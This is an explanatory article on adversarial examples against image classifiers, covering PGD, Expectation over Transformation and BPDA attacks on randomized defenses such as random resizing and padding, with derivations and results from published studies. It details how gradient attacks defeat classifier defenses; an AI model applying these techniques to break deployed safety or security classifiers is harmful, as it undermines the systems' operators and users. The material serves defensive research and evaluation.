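# Randomized defenses against adversarial examples: noisy gradients and false robustness

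## Adversarial examples, gradient attacks and defenses that use random numbers

An adversarial example is an input that an attacker has changed slightly, within a fixed limit, so that a classifier mislabels it. In the usual case, the attacker changes many pixels of a photograph by amounts too small for a person to notice, and a neural network that labelled the original correctly puts the altered copy in another class. The US standards agency NIST (2025) classes this as an evasion attack because it targets a trained model in use, whereas a poisoning attack interferes with training. NIST credits two groups, working independently in 2013, with discovering that gradient optimization produces such inputs efficiently.

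A randomized defense draws new random numbers each time it classifies an input. It may resize the image at random, switch off a random selection of units inside the network, or pick one of several models. The same image can then receive different scores, and sometimes different labels, if it is submitted twice. Designers of these defenses hoped that an attacker could not fit a perturbation to a classifier that keeps changing.

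### How a gradient attack works

The perturbation budget, written ε, limits how much an attacker may change an input, and its meaning depends on the norm used to measure the change. Under the ℓ∞ norm, no single pixel value may change by more than ε; under the ℓ2 norm, the Euclidean length of the whole change may not exceed ε. *RobustBench* (Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues, 2020), a public leaderboard for robust models, set the ℓ∞ budget at 8/255 for CIFAR-10, a collection of small images in ten classes, and at 4/255 for the larger photographs of ImageNet. Pixel values run from 0 to 255, so 8/255 allows a shift of eight brightness levels, or about 0.031 on a scale from 0 to 1, a figure that recurs throughout this literature.

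To find a harmful change within the budget, the attacker uses the loss L(θ, x, y), which grows as the model with weights θ gives less probability to the correct label y of the input x. Training adjusts the weights to lower the loss, whereas an attack keeps the weights fixed and adjusts the input to raise it. The input gradient, ∇ₓL, gives the rate at which the loss would rise with a small increase in each pixel value.

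The simplest attack, the fast gradient sign method (FGSM), moves every pixel by the full budget in the direction of its gradient's sign. Projected gradient descent (PGD) takes many smaller steps. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, write one step as

$$x^{t+1} = \Pi_{x+\mathcal{S}}\left(x^{t} + \alpha\,\operatorname{sgn}\left(\nabla_x L(\theta, x^{t}, y)\right)\right)$$

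Here α is the step size and 𝒮 is the set of allowed perturbations. The sign function keeps only the direction of each gradient entry, up or down, and discards its size. The projection Π then brings the result back within the budget. Under the ℓ∞ norm, it does this by clipping each pixel separately. *Finite Gaussian Neurons* (2023) gives the clipped value as min(xᵢ + ε, max(xᵢ − ε, aᵢ)), where aᵢ is the value before clipping. For example, if a pixel starts at 100, with a budget of 8 and a step size of 2, four upward steps bring it to 108, and a fifth upward step is clipped back to 108.

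Repeating the gradient step makes an attack much stronger. In an experiment in *A Review of Adversarial Attack and Defense for Classification Methods* (2021), an undefended CIFAR-10 network classified 93.34% of the unattacked test images correctly. With an ℓ∞ budget of 0.03, the single-step FGSM attack reduced accuracy to 47.61%, and PGD, which repeats the step, reduced it to 0.01%.

Clean accuracy is the share of inputs that the model classifies correctly without an attack. Robust accuracy is, strictly, the share it classifies correctly under every perturbation in the budget. Nobody can compute robust accuracy exactly for a network of useful size, and Croce and colleagues note that the problem is NP-hard even for single-layer networks. Papers instead report the share that the model classifies correctly under a particular attack, which is an upper bound on the true robust accuracy. If a paper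 reports 60% for a defense, the true figure may be 60%, or it may be close to zero because the attack's search got stuck before it found perturbations that fool the model.

PGD became a standard attack because it seldom seemed to get stuck at poor solutions. Mądry and colleagues restarted it from 100,000 random points around each of five images and found that the final losses clustered tightly, with no outliers. They conjectured that no other attack that uses only gradients would do much better, and *Adversarial Robustness of Vision in Open Foundation Models* (2025) still treats PGD as the standard benchmark. However, the experiments by Mądry and colleagues used networks with well-behaved gradients, and a failed PGD run is good evidence of robustness only where the gradient is informative.

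### What the attacker knows

Most work on randomized defenses uses the threat model from *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (Athalye, Carlini and Wagner, 2018). The white-box attacker in this model knows the architecture, the weights and the full details of the defense, including the distribution of its random numbers. The attacker does not know the draw, which is the particular sample of randomness (one resize pattern, one set of deactivated units) that the defense will use on the submitted input. An attacker who also knew the draw would face an ordinary deterministic network. Few real attackers know as much as the white-box attacker, but NIST justifies studying this case by the need to test a system against a worst-case adversary.

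The threat model does not limit computing time, and designers and attackers have disagreed about whether that time should count toward robustness. *MOAT* (2026) protects image models against inputs built to increase the computation they require, partly by resizing each image at random. It claims as an advantage that an informed attacker would need much longer for each attack, because they would have to average gradients over many random draws, a technique called Expectation over Transformation (EOT). Athalye and colleagues had rejected this kind of argument eight years earlier, on the grounds that a defense is not more robust than another just because generating an adversarial example against it takes ten seconds instead of one. Their position is the right one for measuring whether adversarial examples exist, though a defender facing attackers with limited computing time may still care how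 long an attack takes.

### Gradient masking and its causes

A defense causes gradient masking when it "does not have useful gradients" for an attack to follow. Adversarial examples still exist, but standard gradient attacks fail to find them. Athalye and colleagues use the narrower term obfuscated gradients for defenses that mask gradients by design, as opposed to networks whose gradients become misleading during training. They list signs of the problem, such as a one-step attack beating an iterative one, an attack without access to the model beating one with full access, or random sampling finding adversarial examples that the gradient attack missed.

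"Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security" distinguishes shattered gradients, vanishing or exploding gradients, and stochastic gradients. Shattered gradients are missing or incorrect because the defense contains a non-differentiable operation, such as rounding, or is numerically unstable. Vanishing or exploding gradients shrink towards zero or grow without bound, usually because the defense feeds the output of one network evaluation into the next many times.

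A randomized defense can be written as f(x; r), where r is the random draw. For any fixed r, this may be an ordinary differentiable network, and backpropagation returns its exact gradient. But the defense will probably use a different r on the next query, which changes the gradient, so the attacker faces stochastic gradients. A white-box attacker wants to raise the expected loss, which is the average of the loss L over all draws, and the gradient from a single draw can be a bad estimate of that average's gradient. At every step of PGD, if the random part of a pixel's gradient outweighs the part common to all draws, the gradient's sign can be wrong, and the pixel then moves a full step in the wrong direction. An attacker who instead freezes one draw and attacks only that can end up with a perturbation that works for the frozen draw and fails on the next. In both cases, the reported robust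 accuracy stays high.

For shattered gradients, attackers use a different method, Backward Pass Differentiable Approximation (BPDA). They run the real defense on the forward pass, including its non-differentiable step, but replace that step with a similar differentiable function (often the identity) when computing the gradient on the backward pass.

A defense can have several of these faults at once. For example, some random image transformations are also non-differentiable, so the attacker needs both techniques.

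### From random draws to one answer

Randomized defenses can change the input, by resizing it randomly or adding noise; the activations, which are the intermediate values that pass between layers; or the weights, by sampling them from a probability distribution instead of fixing them. They can also choose among several models at random. MagNet, one of the defenses in the 2021 review, trains several auto-encoders (networks that compress an image and rebuild it) and filters each input through a randomly chosen one.

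A randomized defense also needs a decision rule, which turns draws into a label. With a single draw, the defense runs once and returns the top class. With a majority vote, it runs n times and returns the class that came top most often. The third possibility is the mean score, which Sitawarin, Golan-Strieb and Wagner (2022), in *Demystifying the Adversarial Robustness of Random Transformation Defenses*, apply to random transformations of the input:

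$$\bar{s}(x) = \frac{s(x; r_1) + s(x; r_2) + \cdots + s(x; r_n)}{n}$$

Here r₁ to rₙ are the n draws, and s(x; r) is the list of class scores under draw r. The scores come from the softmax function, which turns the network's raw outputs into positive numbers that sum to one. The defense returns the class with the highest average score.

The vote and the mean can pick different classes. Suppose there are two classes, and three draws give the correct class scores of 0.55, 0.55 and 0.05. The correct class wins the vote two to one, but its mean score is only about 0.38, so the other class wins on the mean. Sitawarin and colleagues found that the mean score worked better than the vote in their experiments. As n grows, either rule converges to a fixed answer for almost every input, and the average decision boundary separates inputs with different fixed answers. This boundary depends on the rule,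 so a description of the defense is incomplete without it.

### What counts as a successful attack

The same adversarial image may fool a randomized classifier on one query and fail on the next, whereas a deterministic classifier gives the same result every time. Robust accuracy therefore has to be defined differently for randomized classifiers, which is partly why Croce and colleagues excluded them from their leaderboard.

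The criterion most favorable to the attacker counts an input as broken if the defense gets it wrong at least once. Lucas, Jagielski and colleagues (2023), in *Randomness in ML Defenses Helps Persistent Attackers and Hinders Evaluators*, use it for settings where attackers can easily make many queries and one mistake is enough, as when somebody resubmits the same file until it passes a filter. Sitawarin and colleagues report accuracy averaged over ten independent runs, so an input that the defense gets wrong in three runs counts as 0.3 of a failure. Athalye and colleagues used a much stricter test for some of their results, counting an attack as successful only if the defense was wrong ten times out of ten.

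The choice of criterion can determine whether a defense is judged robust. Suppose the defense errs on a given attacked image with probability q, and the trials are independent. Over ten trials, the probability of at least one error is 1 − (1 − q)¹⁰, the expected average error rate is q, and the probability of ten errors is q¹⁰.

| Error rate per trial (q) | Wrong at least once in ten | Wrong on average | Wrong ten times out of ten |
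|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 65% | 10% | about 1 in 10 billion |
| 60% | 99.99% | 60% | 0.6% |
| 95% | nearly 100% | 95% | 60% |

A trial here is one complete answer from the defense, which takes one draw under a single-draw rule and a hundred draws under a rule that votes over a hundred. An attack that passes the ten-out-of-ten test has found an image that the defense gets wrong on nearly every draw, so its success is unlikely to be luck. But a low score on that test is weak evidence that the defense is safe, as the middle row shows.

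### The ICLR 2018 case study

Athalye and colleagues tried their techniques on defenses from papers accepted at the 2018 International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR), a leading machine-learning conference. They examined all nine defenses described as robust against a white-box attacker without a mathematical proof, counting one detection method that its creators had not proposed as a defense. Seven of the nine relied on obfuscated gradients. The new attacks broke six of these completely and one partially, each within the original paper's threat model.

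Two of the seven defenses, random resizing and stochastic activation pruning, seemed strong because their gradients were stochastic. A third, proposed by Guo and colleagues, was a set of image transformations, some of them both random and non-differentiable. Guo and colleagues had called the attacker's lack of access to the random draws "particularly crucial" to a strong defense. EOT and BPDA together reduced the strongest version's accuracy to 0% at the smallest perturbation budget that Guo and colleagues had considered. The attacks only partly succeeded against one defense, Defense-GAN, which uses a generative model to clean the input and kept 55% accuracy on handwritten digits.

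*Erratum Concerning the Obfuscated Gradients Attack on Stochastic Activation Pruning* (Dhillon and Carlini, 2020) reported that the 2018 attack on stochastic activation pruning had been tested on a faulty implementation and failed on the correct one. A modified attack broke the correct implementation too, so the total of six broken defenses is unchanged.

The two papers whose defenses did not obfuscate gradients both used adversarial training, which trains the network on correctly labeled adversarial examples. The version by Mądry and colleagues was 47% accurate on CIFAR-10 under attacks with a budget of 0.031. This accuracy is far lower than that originally reported for several of the broken defenses.

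Nine papers from one conference are too few to show that randomness never helps, and the seven failures had several causes. NIST observes that stronger attacks have often broken published defenses, and it names only three classes of defense that have proven resilient: adversarial training, formal verification and randomized smoothing. Randomized smoothing is itself a randomized defense, because it classifies many noisy copies of each input.

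Researchers still propose new stochastic defenses, and some now apply the 2018 tools to their own work. *DRIFT* (2025) reports a check that uses both EOT and BPDA and compares the computed gradient with the slope measured by nudging the input slightly in each direction. The gradient and slope agreed closely. The check reuses the same random numbers for the paired measurements, so this agreement indicates that the gradient is accurate for those draws, but it doesn't show how much the gradient changes between sets of draws.

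## Why one gradient sample misleads the attacker and an average does not

Expectation over Transformation (EOT) began as a way to fool classifiers in the physical world. An ordinary adversarial image often stops working once somebody prints it and photographs the print from another angle, because the classifier then receives a rotated, rescaled and differently lit version. Athalye, Engstrom and colleagues (2017), in *Synthesizing Robust Adversarial Examples*, searched instead for one altered image or object that would fool the classifier across a whole range of such versions. Their attack looks for the input x′ that maximizes

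$$\mathbb{E}_{t\sim T}\left[\log P(\hat{y}\mid t(x')) - \lambda\, d(t(x'), t(x))\right]$$

Here t is a transformation, such as a rotation, drawn at random from a distribution T. The first term is the classifier's log-probability for ŷ, the wrong class the attacker wants. The second term, weighted by λ, penalizes visible differences between the altered and original versions. At every step, the attack estimates the gradient of this average by drawing new transformations and differentiating through each one.

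The best-known result was a 3D-printed turtle whose surface pattern came from this procedure. A standard ImageNet classifier labeled the turtle a rifle in 82 of 100 photographs taken from many viewpoints, chose another wrong class in 16 and recognized a turtle in two. The researchers also altered 1,000 flat images and tested each under 1,000 random combinations of rotation, scaling, shifting, brightness change and noise. Accuracy fell from 70.0% on the original images to 0.9% on the altered ones, and the classifier chose the attacker's target class 96.4% of the time on average.

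To attack a randomized defense, the attacker replaces the camera's variation with the defense's own random numbers. This should be easier in one respect, because a white-box attacker knows the defense's distribution exactly and can sample from it at will, whereas the makers of the turtle had to guess how lighting, printing errors and camera noise would vary.

Athalye, Engstrom and colleagues concluded that defenses that randomly transform the input are not secure. Their experiments did not fully establish this, because the researchers penalized the size of the change without holding it to a fixed budget, and some of the changes were noticeable. They also observed that a wider distribution of transformations generally requires a larger perturbation, so a wide enough distribution could defeat an attacker limited to 8/255. Better evidence came from the ICLR 2018 case study, in which Athalye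 and colleagues kept to the budgets set by the defenses' designers.

### The gradient of the expected loss

For a defense f(x; r) with random draw r, the expected loss that the attacker wants to raise is

$$J(x) = \mathbb{E}_{r}\left[L(f(x;r), y)\right]$$

EOT relies on the identity

$$\nabla_x J(x) = \mathbb{E}_{r}\left[\nabla_x L(f(x;r), y)\right]$$

which means that the gradient of the average loss is the average of the individual gradients. If the defense has a finite number of possible draws with fixed probabilities, this is the ordinary rule that the derivative of a sum is the sum of the derivatives. For a continuous range of draws, such as Gaussian noise, the identity holds under these conditions:

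- The distribution of r does not depend on x.
- For almost every draw, the loss is differentiable at x.
- Near x, the loss under draw r changes at a rate of at most C(r), and the average of C(r) over all draws is finite.

The common activation function ReLU, which replaces negative values with zero, has a kink at zero, where it has no derivative. This seldom matters, because the probability that an input lands exactly on a kink is usually zero. Operations that make the loss jump, such as rounding, are a more serious problem because they violate the third condition.

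Some defenses violate the first condition. Stochastic activation pruning, for example, drops units with probabilities that depend on their activations, and the activations depend on the image. If p(r; x) is the probability of draw r for input x, the correct gradient becomes

$$\nabla_x J(x) = \mathbb{E}_{r}\left[\nabla_x L + L\,\nabla_x \log p(r;x)\right]$$

Ordinary backpropagation through a sampled network omits the second term, which accounts for how changing the image makes some draws more likely. In *Stochastic First- and Zeroth-order Methods for Nonconvex Stochastic Programming*, Ghadimi and Lan (2013) list problems of this kind among the applications of their theory and point to methods for getting gradients that are correct on average.

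When the identity holds, an attacker can estimate the gradient by sampling m independent draws and averaging:

$$\hat{g}_m = \frac{1}{m}\sum_{j=1}^{m}\nabla_x L(f(x;r_j), y)$$

This estimate is correct on average for any number of draws m, including m = 1, but a single draw may lie far from the average. If one pixel's gradient has variance σ² across draws, the estimate has variance σ²/m and standard deviation σ/√m, so halving the typical error takes four times as many draws.

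Inserted into PGD, the estimate gives

$$x^{t+1} = \Pi_{x+\mathcal{S}}\left(x^{t} + \alpha\,\operatorname{sgn}\left(\frac{1}{m}\sum_{j=1}^{m}\nabla_x L(f(x^{t};r_j^{t}), y)\right)\right)$$

The superscript on r means that the attacker makes new random draws at each step. An attack with k steps and m draws per step computes k × m gradients, so 100 steps with 30 draws each require 3,000 gradients, instead of the 100 that plain PGD would use. Gao, Shumailov and colleagues (2022), in *On the Limitations of Stochastic Pre-processing Defenses*, use this product to compare how much computation attacks need. The product can overstate how long an attack takes, because a graphics processor can often handle the draws within a step in parallel, while the steps must run in sequence.

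Attackers have usually chosen the number of samples, m, by rule of thumb. Athalye and colleagues found that ten draws gave useful gradients against stochastic activation pruning, and *Stochastic Security* (2020) gives 10 to 30 as the typical range in the literature. For three-dimensional objects, Athalye, Engstrom and colleagues averaged gradients from 40 rendered views. Rendering was slow, so they reused up to 80% of the views from one step to the next and rendered as few as eight new ones. As a result, the errors in successive steps were not independent.

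### How many draws give the right sign

Under the ℓ∞ norm, PGD uses only the sign of each pixel's gradient, so its success depends on how often the estimate has the right sign. Suppose one pixel's gradient is normally distributed across draws, with a mean of 0.1 and a standard deviation of 0.5. Raising the pixel value then increases the expected loss, but the noise in a single draw is five times as large as the signal. The average of m draws has the right sign with probability Φ(0.1√m / 0.5) = Φ(0.2√m), where Φ is the standard normal cumulative distribution function.

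| Draws averaged (m) | Standard deviation of the average | Chance of the right sign | Progress compared with perfect signs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.58 | 16% |
| 10 | 0.16 | 0.74 | 47% |
| 30 | 0.09 | 0.86 | 73% |
| 100 | 0.05 | 0.98 | 95% |

The last column is the chance of a right step minus the chance of a wrong one. If every pixel in an image behaved like this one, a small step based on one draw would achieve on average 16% of the increase in expected loss that a step with all the correct signs would give. A one-step attack such as FGSM with a single draw would therefore waste most of its perturbation budget, and its failure would be little evidence that the defense is robust.

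To get the sign of a pixel's gradient right with probability 0.98, the attacker needs about 4(σ/μ)² draws, where μ is the gradient's mean and σ its standard deviation. That is 100 draws in the example, and it would be 400 if the mean were half as large or the standard deviation twice as large. An attack can succeed without this accuracy at every pixel because, for a given amount of noise, the signs are hardest to determine at the pixels with the smallest mean gradients, which affect the loss least.

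### Many small steps also average

PGD takes many steps, and their random errors partly cancel. Suppose the attacker uses one new draw per step and the example pixel's gradient keeps the same mean and spread throughout. Each step moves the pixel in the right direction with probability 0.58. After 100 steps, the pixel has taken about 58 steps in the right direction and 42 in the wrong one, a net drift of about 16 steps with a standard deviation of about 10. There is about a 93% chance that the pixel has moved in the right direction overall.

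An attacker who averaged the same 100 gradients before taking a single step would get the direction right with probability 0.98. The one-draw method does slightly worse because the sign function discards the size of each gradient before the steps add up, so a small gradient with the wrong sign moves the input as far as a large one with the right sign. Still, an attacker who was going to take 100 steps anyway gets most of the benefit of averaging without computing any extra gradients.

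This works only if the steps are small compared with the budget. Otherwise the pixel keeps hitting the limit, and the projection erases part of its accumulated drift. With a budget of eight brightness levels and steps of two levels, the example pixel would in the long run be on the wrong side of its original value about 15% of the time and exactly at that value another 8%. With steps of half a level, it would be on the wrong side less than 1% of the time, but it would need about 100 steps to drift from its original value to the limit.

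Gao and colleagues call this effect an "implicit expectation across iterations". They found that plain PGD, with more or smaller steps where necessary, could break several defenses that earlier attackers had broken with EOT. A result from speech recognition also suggests that explicit averaging may help a many-step attack only a little. In *Sequential Randomized Smoothing for Adversarially Robust Speech Recognition*, Olivier and Raj (2021) defended a speech recognizer by adding Gaussian noise to the recording, and attacked it with 50 steps of PGD. For the quietest perturbations they tested, the defended system's word error rate was 29% when the attack used one gradient per step and 34% when it averaged 16 gradients. The comparison covers only 100 recordings.

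Implicit averaging works only if the attacker samples a new draw at each step, because reusing one draw repeats the same error. The average gradient must also stay roughly the same while the steps accumulate. If the loss surface curves sharply, the best direction may change before the noise cancels, so averaging the gradient over several draws at each point is safer.

### How quickly a noisy search converges

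The theory of stochastic gradient descent, which minimizes a function by following noisy estimates of its gradient, describes the trade-off between steps and draws more generally. Sitawarin and colleagues apply a result from Ghadimi and Lan to attacks on random transformations. The result concerns minimization, so for an attacker the function to minimize is the negative of the expected loss. It assumes that:

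- This function is convex, meaning that it has no local minimum apart from the global one.
- It is smooth, meaning that its gradient changes by at most β times the distance moved, for some constant β.
- The gradient estimates are correct on average, and their expected squared distance from the true gradient is at most σ². (Here σ measures the noise in the whole gradient, not in one pixel.)

Let D be the distance from the starting point to the best solution. After T steps of constant size γ, with γ no larger than 1/β, the theorem implies that the expected error is at most

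$$\frac{D^2}{\gamma T} + \gamma\sigma^2$$

The error here is the gap between the value that the search reaches and the best possible value. Larger steps reduce the first term, because the search covers the distance sooner, but they increase the second, because each step carries more noise. Setting γ to the smaller of 1/β and D/(σ√T) balances the two and gives the rate that Sitawarin and colleagues quote:

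$$O\left(\frac{1}{T} + \frac{\sigma}{\sqrt{T}}\right)$$

The O notation leaves out constant factors. The first term would remain even with exact gradients, and the second comes from the noise. In a long enough search the second term dominates, and the attacker must then take four times as many steps to halve the error.

Averaging m draws per step replaces σ with σ/√m, so the second term becomes σ/√(mT). This depends only on mT, the total number of gradients, whereas the first term depends only on the number of steps. For a fixed number of gradients, the bound is therefore lowest when the attacker uses one draw per step, since that allows the most steps. In this idealized setting, explicit averaging helps only if the draws can run in parallel.

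Neural networks don't meet the assumptions. Their loss is neither convex nor concave in the input, and networks with ReLU activations are not smooth. PGD also differs from the algorithm in the theorem because it projects its steps and uses only the signs of the gradient. *Mini-batch Stochastic Approximation Methods for Nonconvex Stochastic Composite Optimization* (Ghadimi, Lan and Zhang, 2013) extends the theory to constrained problems with a projected method that averages several samples per step, but it does not cover sign steps. The advice to use one draw per step can be wrong in practice. Gao and colleagues found that averaging worked better for the same amount of computation against a defense that added strong noise.

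For smooth functions that are not convex, Ghadimi and Lan prove only that the search reaches a point where the gradient is small on average. That point may be a poor local maximum of the attacker's loss or lie in a flat region, so the search can miss an adversarial example elsewhere in the perturbation budget. Noise also slows the search for such a point. The number of steps needed to bring the expected squared length of the gradient below a tolerance τ is proportional to 1/τ² with noisy gradients and to 1/τ with exact ones.

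The rate still correctly predicts that noisier gradients make weaker attacks. Sitawarin and colleagues measured the gradient variance of several attack objectives against the same random transformations, and objectives with lower variance generally reduced accuracy more.

### When averaging fails

Averaging reduces random error but not systematic error. Suppose a defense adds random noise to a pixel and then rounds the result to a whole number. For any fixed draw, a tiny change in the pixel almost never changes the rounded value, so the gradient is zero, and averaging over more draws also gives zero. The expected loss may still have a slope, because raising the pixel makes rounding up more likely. The attacker can therefore combine EOT with BPDA, which computes the gradient using a differentiable substitute for the rounding. Olivier and Raj did this for a non-differentiable noise filter,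 with the identity function as the substitute. But if the substitute is a poor match for the real operation, more draws only estimate the wrong gradient more precisely. Sitawarin and colleagues found such a mismatch with a small neural network used as the substitute for random cropping, which can move pixels farther than the network's design allowed.

Very high variance can make a reliable estimate impractical, because the number of samples required grows with the square of the noise-to-signal ratio. Occasional huge gradients make this worse, since a single one can outweigh all the others in an average of ten. Athalye and colleagues encountered exploding gradients when attacking stochastic activation pruning, because the computation divided by numbers close to zero, and they had to fix the problem separately.

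Sometimes the attack fails because no adversarial perturbation exists. Athalye, Engstrom and colleagues give the extreme case of a transformation that replaces every pixel with a uniformly random value. No perturbation can affect the output, but the defense would also be useless as a classifier.

An attacker can also estimate the expected loss accurately and still be maximizing the wrong quantity, because the defense's decision rule need not depend on the average loss. Suppose that there are two classes and ten equally likely draws, and that the loss is the usual cross-entropy, −log p, where p is the score of the correct class. The attacker has two candidate perturbations:

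| | Scores of the correct class | Average loss | Mean score | Defense's answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perturbation A | 0.9 in nine draws, 0.0001 in one | 1.02 | 0.81 | Correct |
| Perturbation B | 0.45 in all ten draws | 0.80 | 0.45 | Wrong |

Perturbation A has the higher average loss, so an attacker maximizing that average would choose it, although only B changes the defense's answer under a mean-score rule or a majority vote. Most of A's loss comes from one draw on which the network is confidently wrong. That draw also has too much influence on the gradient of the expected loss. With two classes, the gradient weights each draw by 1 − p, where p is the probability the network gives the correct class, so the draw that is already wrong gets nearly ten times the weight of each draw that the attacker still needs to change.

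The attacker can avoid this mismatch by averaging the scores before computing the loss. But with cross-entropy, a small sample then gives a slightly biased estimate, because the logarithm of an average differs from the average of the logarithms. Sitawarin and colleagues found that attacks using this objective, or others that average the network's raw outputs, were stronger than attacks using the standard EOT loss.

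The gradients of different draws can also cancel. Suppose a defense picks one of two models at random, and raising a pixel fools one model while lowering it fools the other. The average gradient may be zero even though either change would fool the defense half the time. *On the Robustness of Randomized Ensembles to Adversarial Perturbations* (2023) notes that the attacker can already compute the average exactly when the set of models is small, so more sampling cannot help. In *Adversarial Vulnerability of Randomized Ensembles*, Dbouk and Shanbhag (2022) proved for randomly chosen linear classifiers that PGD on the exact expected loss can miss adversarial perturbations within the budget.

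## Random resizing and padding

Random resizing and padding is one of the simplest randomized defenses. In *Mitigating Adversarial Effects Through Randomization*, Xie, Zhang and colleagues (2017) added a random resizing step and a random padding step in front of an existing image classifier, which they left unchanged. Both steps are differentiable, so an attacker can compute the exact gradient for any one random draw, and the randomness is the only obstacle the defense adds.

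The defense starts from an image of 299 × 299 pixels. It picks a whole number r from 299 to 330, resizes the image to r × r, places the result at a random position in a 331 × 331 frame, and fills the rest of the frame with zeros. An image r pixels wide fits into the frame at 332 − r horizontal positions and as many vertical ones, so the number of possible patterns is

$$\sum_{r=299}^{330}(332-r)^2 = 33^2 + 32^2 + \cdots + 2^2 = 12{,}528$$

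The patterns are not equally likely if the defense picks the size first and then the position, each uniformly. The smallest size has 1,089 positions and the largest has four. Half of all draws come from the 16 largest sizes, which together have only 1,784 patterns.

Xie and colleagues reasoned that iterative attacks fit their perturbations too closely to one network and one exact input, so resizing or shifting the image might destroy the structure that makes a perturbation work. They expected this to protect even against a white-box attacker, who cannot predict the random resizing and padding.

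### The original tests

The tests used 5,000 ImageNet photographs that all four networks classified correctly, so accuracy without the defense or an attack was 100%. Adding the random layers reduced clean accuracy slightly, to between 97.3% and 99.3% depending on the network. Xie and colleagues ran the defense three times, with one random draw per image each time, and reported the average.

The attacks were FGSM, with budgets of 2, 5 and 10 brightness levels out of 255, and two iterative attacks, DeepFool and Carlini & Wagner (C&W). The iterative attacks look for a small perturbation in the ℓ2 norm that is just enough to change the label, rather than using a fixed budget.

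In each of three settings, the attacker built the perturbation against a fixed target model and then submitted the image to the randomized defense:

- **Vanilla:** The attacker does not know about the random layers and attacks the original network.
- **Single-pattern:** The attacker knows about the layers but attacks one pattern, with the image at its original size in the center of the frame and 16 zeros on each side.
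- **Ensemble-pattern:** The attacker tries to fool the network on 21 patterns at once. Four sizes (299, 307, 315 and 323) each appear in the four corners and the center, and the last pattern is an image of 331 pixels that fills the frame. This setting needed so much computation that Xie and colleagues used only 500 images.

The table gives the accuracy of the defended Inception-v3, a standard ImageNet network.

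| Attack | Vanilla | Single-pattern | Ensemble-pattern |
|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM, budget 2/255 | 65.1% | 63.8% | 41.2% |
| FGSM, budget 10/255 | 52.4% | 51.8% | 32.8% |
| DeepFool | 98.3% | 98.2% | 81.3% |
| C&W | 96.9% | 97.4% | 62.9% |

The defense did better when placed in front of a network trained on adversarial examples generated on several models. With that network, accuracy was at least 86.1% under every attack in all three settings.

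Xie and colleagues acknowledged that the strongest attacker would consider every possible pattern. They dismissed this attack as "computationally impossible" because fooling the network on 12,528 patterns at once would take extremely long and "may not even converge".

### Second place in the 2017 competition

The defense also did well against attacks designed by others. *Adversarial Attacks and Defences Competition* (Kurakin, Goodfellow and colleagues, 2018) describes a contest for the 2017 NIPS conference (now NeurIPS) in which 107 defenses had to classify images altered by 156 attacks, with budgets from 4/255 to 16/255. Xie and colleagues entered the version with the adversarially trained network, narrowed the range of sizes to 310–330, and averaged the predictions over 30 patterns, flipping the image left to right in about half of them. Their entry came second with a score of 0.924, where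 1 would mean classifying every attacked image correctly. The same adversarially trained network on its own scored 0.773 and would have ranked 56th.

These scores measure robustness to attackers who did not know which defense they faced, and they are averages over all the attacks, many of them weak. After the contest, the organizers computed each defense's accuracy against the single attack that reduced it most. This entry scored 25.2%, and the adversarially trained network alone scored 1.9%. The changes therefore helped against these attacks, but an attacker with no knowledge of the defense could still defeat it on about three images out of four.

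One contestant had already found a way to attack a large set of transformations without trying each one. Sangxia Huang's entry, which placed second in both attack tracks, maximized the average loss over random projective transformations, a family that includes rescaling and shifting. At each step, it estimated the gradient from a few random samples, as EOT does. Huang used the sampling to try to keep the perturbation from depending on one exact view, because he wanted images that would fool classifiers he had never seen.

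### Why the ensemble attack failed

The 21-pattern attack failed because it overfitted to its patterns. With C&W, Inception-v3 classified only 0.6% of the attacked images correctly when tested on those same 21 patterns, but 62.9% on patterns the defense drew at random. The perturbation was fitted to the 21 patterns much as a model can memorize a small training set and then do badly on new data. The patterns were also a poor sample. Only 20 of them could occur in practice, because the defense never resizes an image to 331 pixels, and most of those 20 put the image in a corner of the frame.

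C&W probably made the overfitting worse because it looks for small perturbations. An image that barely crosses the decision boundary under 21 patterns has little margin when the pattern changes.

FGSM hardly overfitted. With a budget of 10/255, accuracy was 30.4% on the 21 patterns and 32.8% on fresh draws. A single step is too crude to exploit the details of particular patterns, but also too weak to fool the network on most images. As a result, the lowest accuracy Xie and colleagues reported for Inception-v3 came from the weakest attack. A one-step attack that beats an iterative one is a warning sign of obfuscated gradients, although the comparison is imperfect here because FGSM and C&W limit the perturbation differently.

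Two further experiments by Xie and colleagues show how narrowly the iterative attacks were fitted to the patterns used to create them. In the first, each image was enlarged to 330 pixels and placed in a 331-pixel frame, which allows four positions. The attacker used three of these and the defense used the fourth. Accuracy under C&W was 70.2%, although the image had moved by at most one pixel in each direction. In the second, the attacker enlarged the image to 330 pixels and the defense enlarged it to 331. Accuracy was 97.8%.

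Xie and colleagues took these results as evidence that even tiny changes of position or size are an effective defense. However, the defended network in both experiments was deterministic, because it always used the same position or size. An attacker who included that position or size in the attack would have faced an ordinary undefended network. The experiments therefore measured how badly a perturbation transfers to a position or size that the attacker left out, and they provide little evidence of how well the defense works against an attacker who samples from all of them.

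EOT prevents this overfitting by drawing new patterns at every step. A change that helps only under the current patterns is unlikely to help under the next ones. Over many steps, the attack therefore keeps mainly the changes that raise the loss across the whole distribution.

The attacker also doesn't need to go through all 12,528 patterns, which would take 12,528 gradients per step instead of the ten needed for ten draws. The typical error of an average over m draws, σ/√m, depends on how much the gradients differ between patterns, not on how many patterns exist. Similarly, a poll of 1,000 voters is about as accurate in a large country as in a small one. A designer therefore cannot make such a defense safe just by adding patterns. The new patterns must also make the gradients differ more, which some designers attempt by using many kinds of transformation.

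The attacker also doesn't have to fool the network on every pattern at once, although Xie and colleagues assumed so. A perturbation that fails on only a few patterns will usually still work, because the defense will rarely draw one of them.

### The 2018 re-evaluations

Athalye and colleagues used EOT to attack the defended Inception-v3 under an ℓ∞ budget of 0.031. Accuracy fell to 0.0%, and the attack made the network choose a wrong class that the researchers had picked at random for 100% of the images, even though an attack counted as successful only if the defense was wrong ten times out of ten.

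The two figures in the usual summary of this result, a fall in accuracy from 32.8% to 0%, come from different tests. The 32.8% was measured against FGSM, which had a budget of 10/255 (about 0.039) and only had to produce some wrong label. EOT reached 0% with a smaller budget and a harder goal. The ten-out-of-ten rule makes the result stronger still, because one correct answer in ten draws was enough for an image to pass. Athalye and colleagues used 1,000 images for their ImageNet tests, so if the defense had been right on one draw in a thousand, spread evenly over the images, about ten images would have passed and accuracy would have been about 1%.

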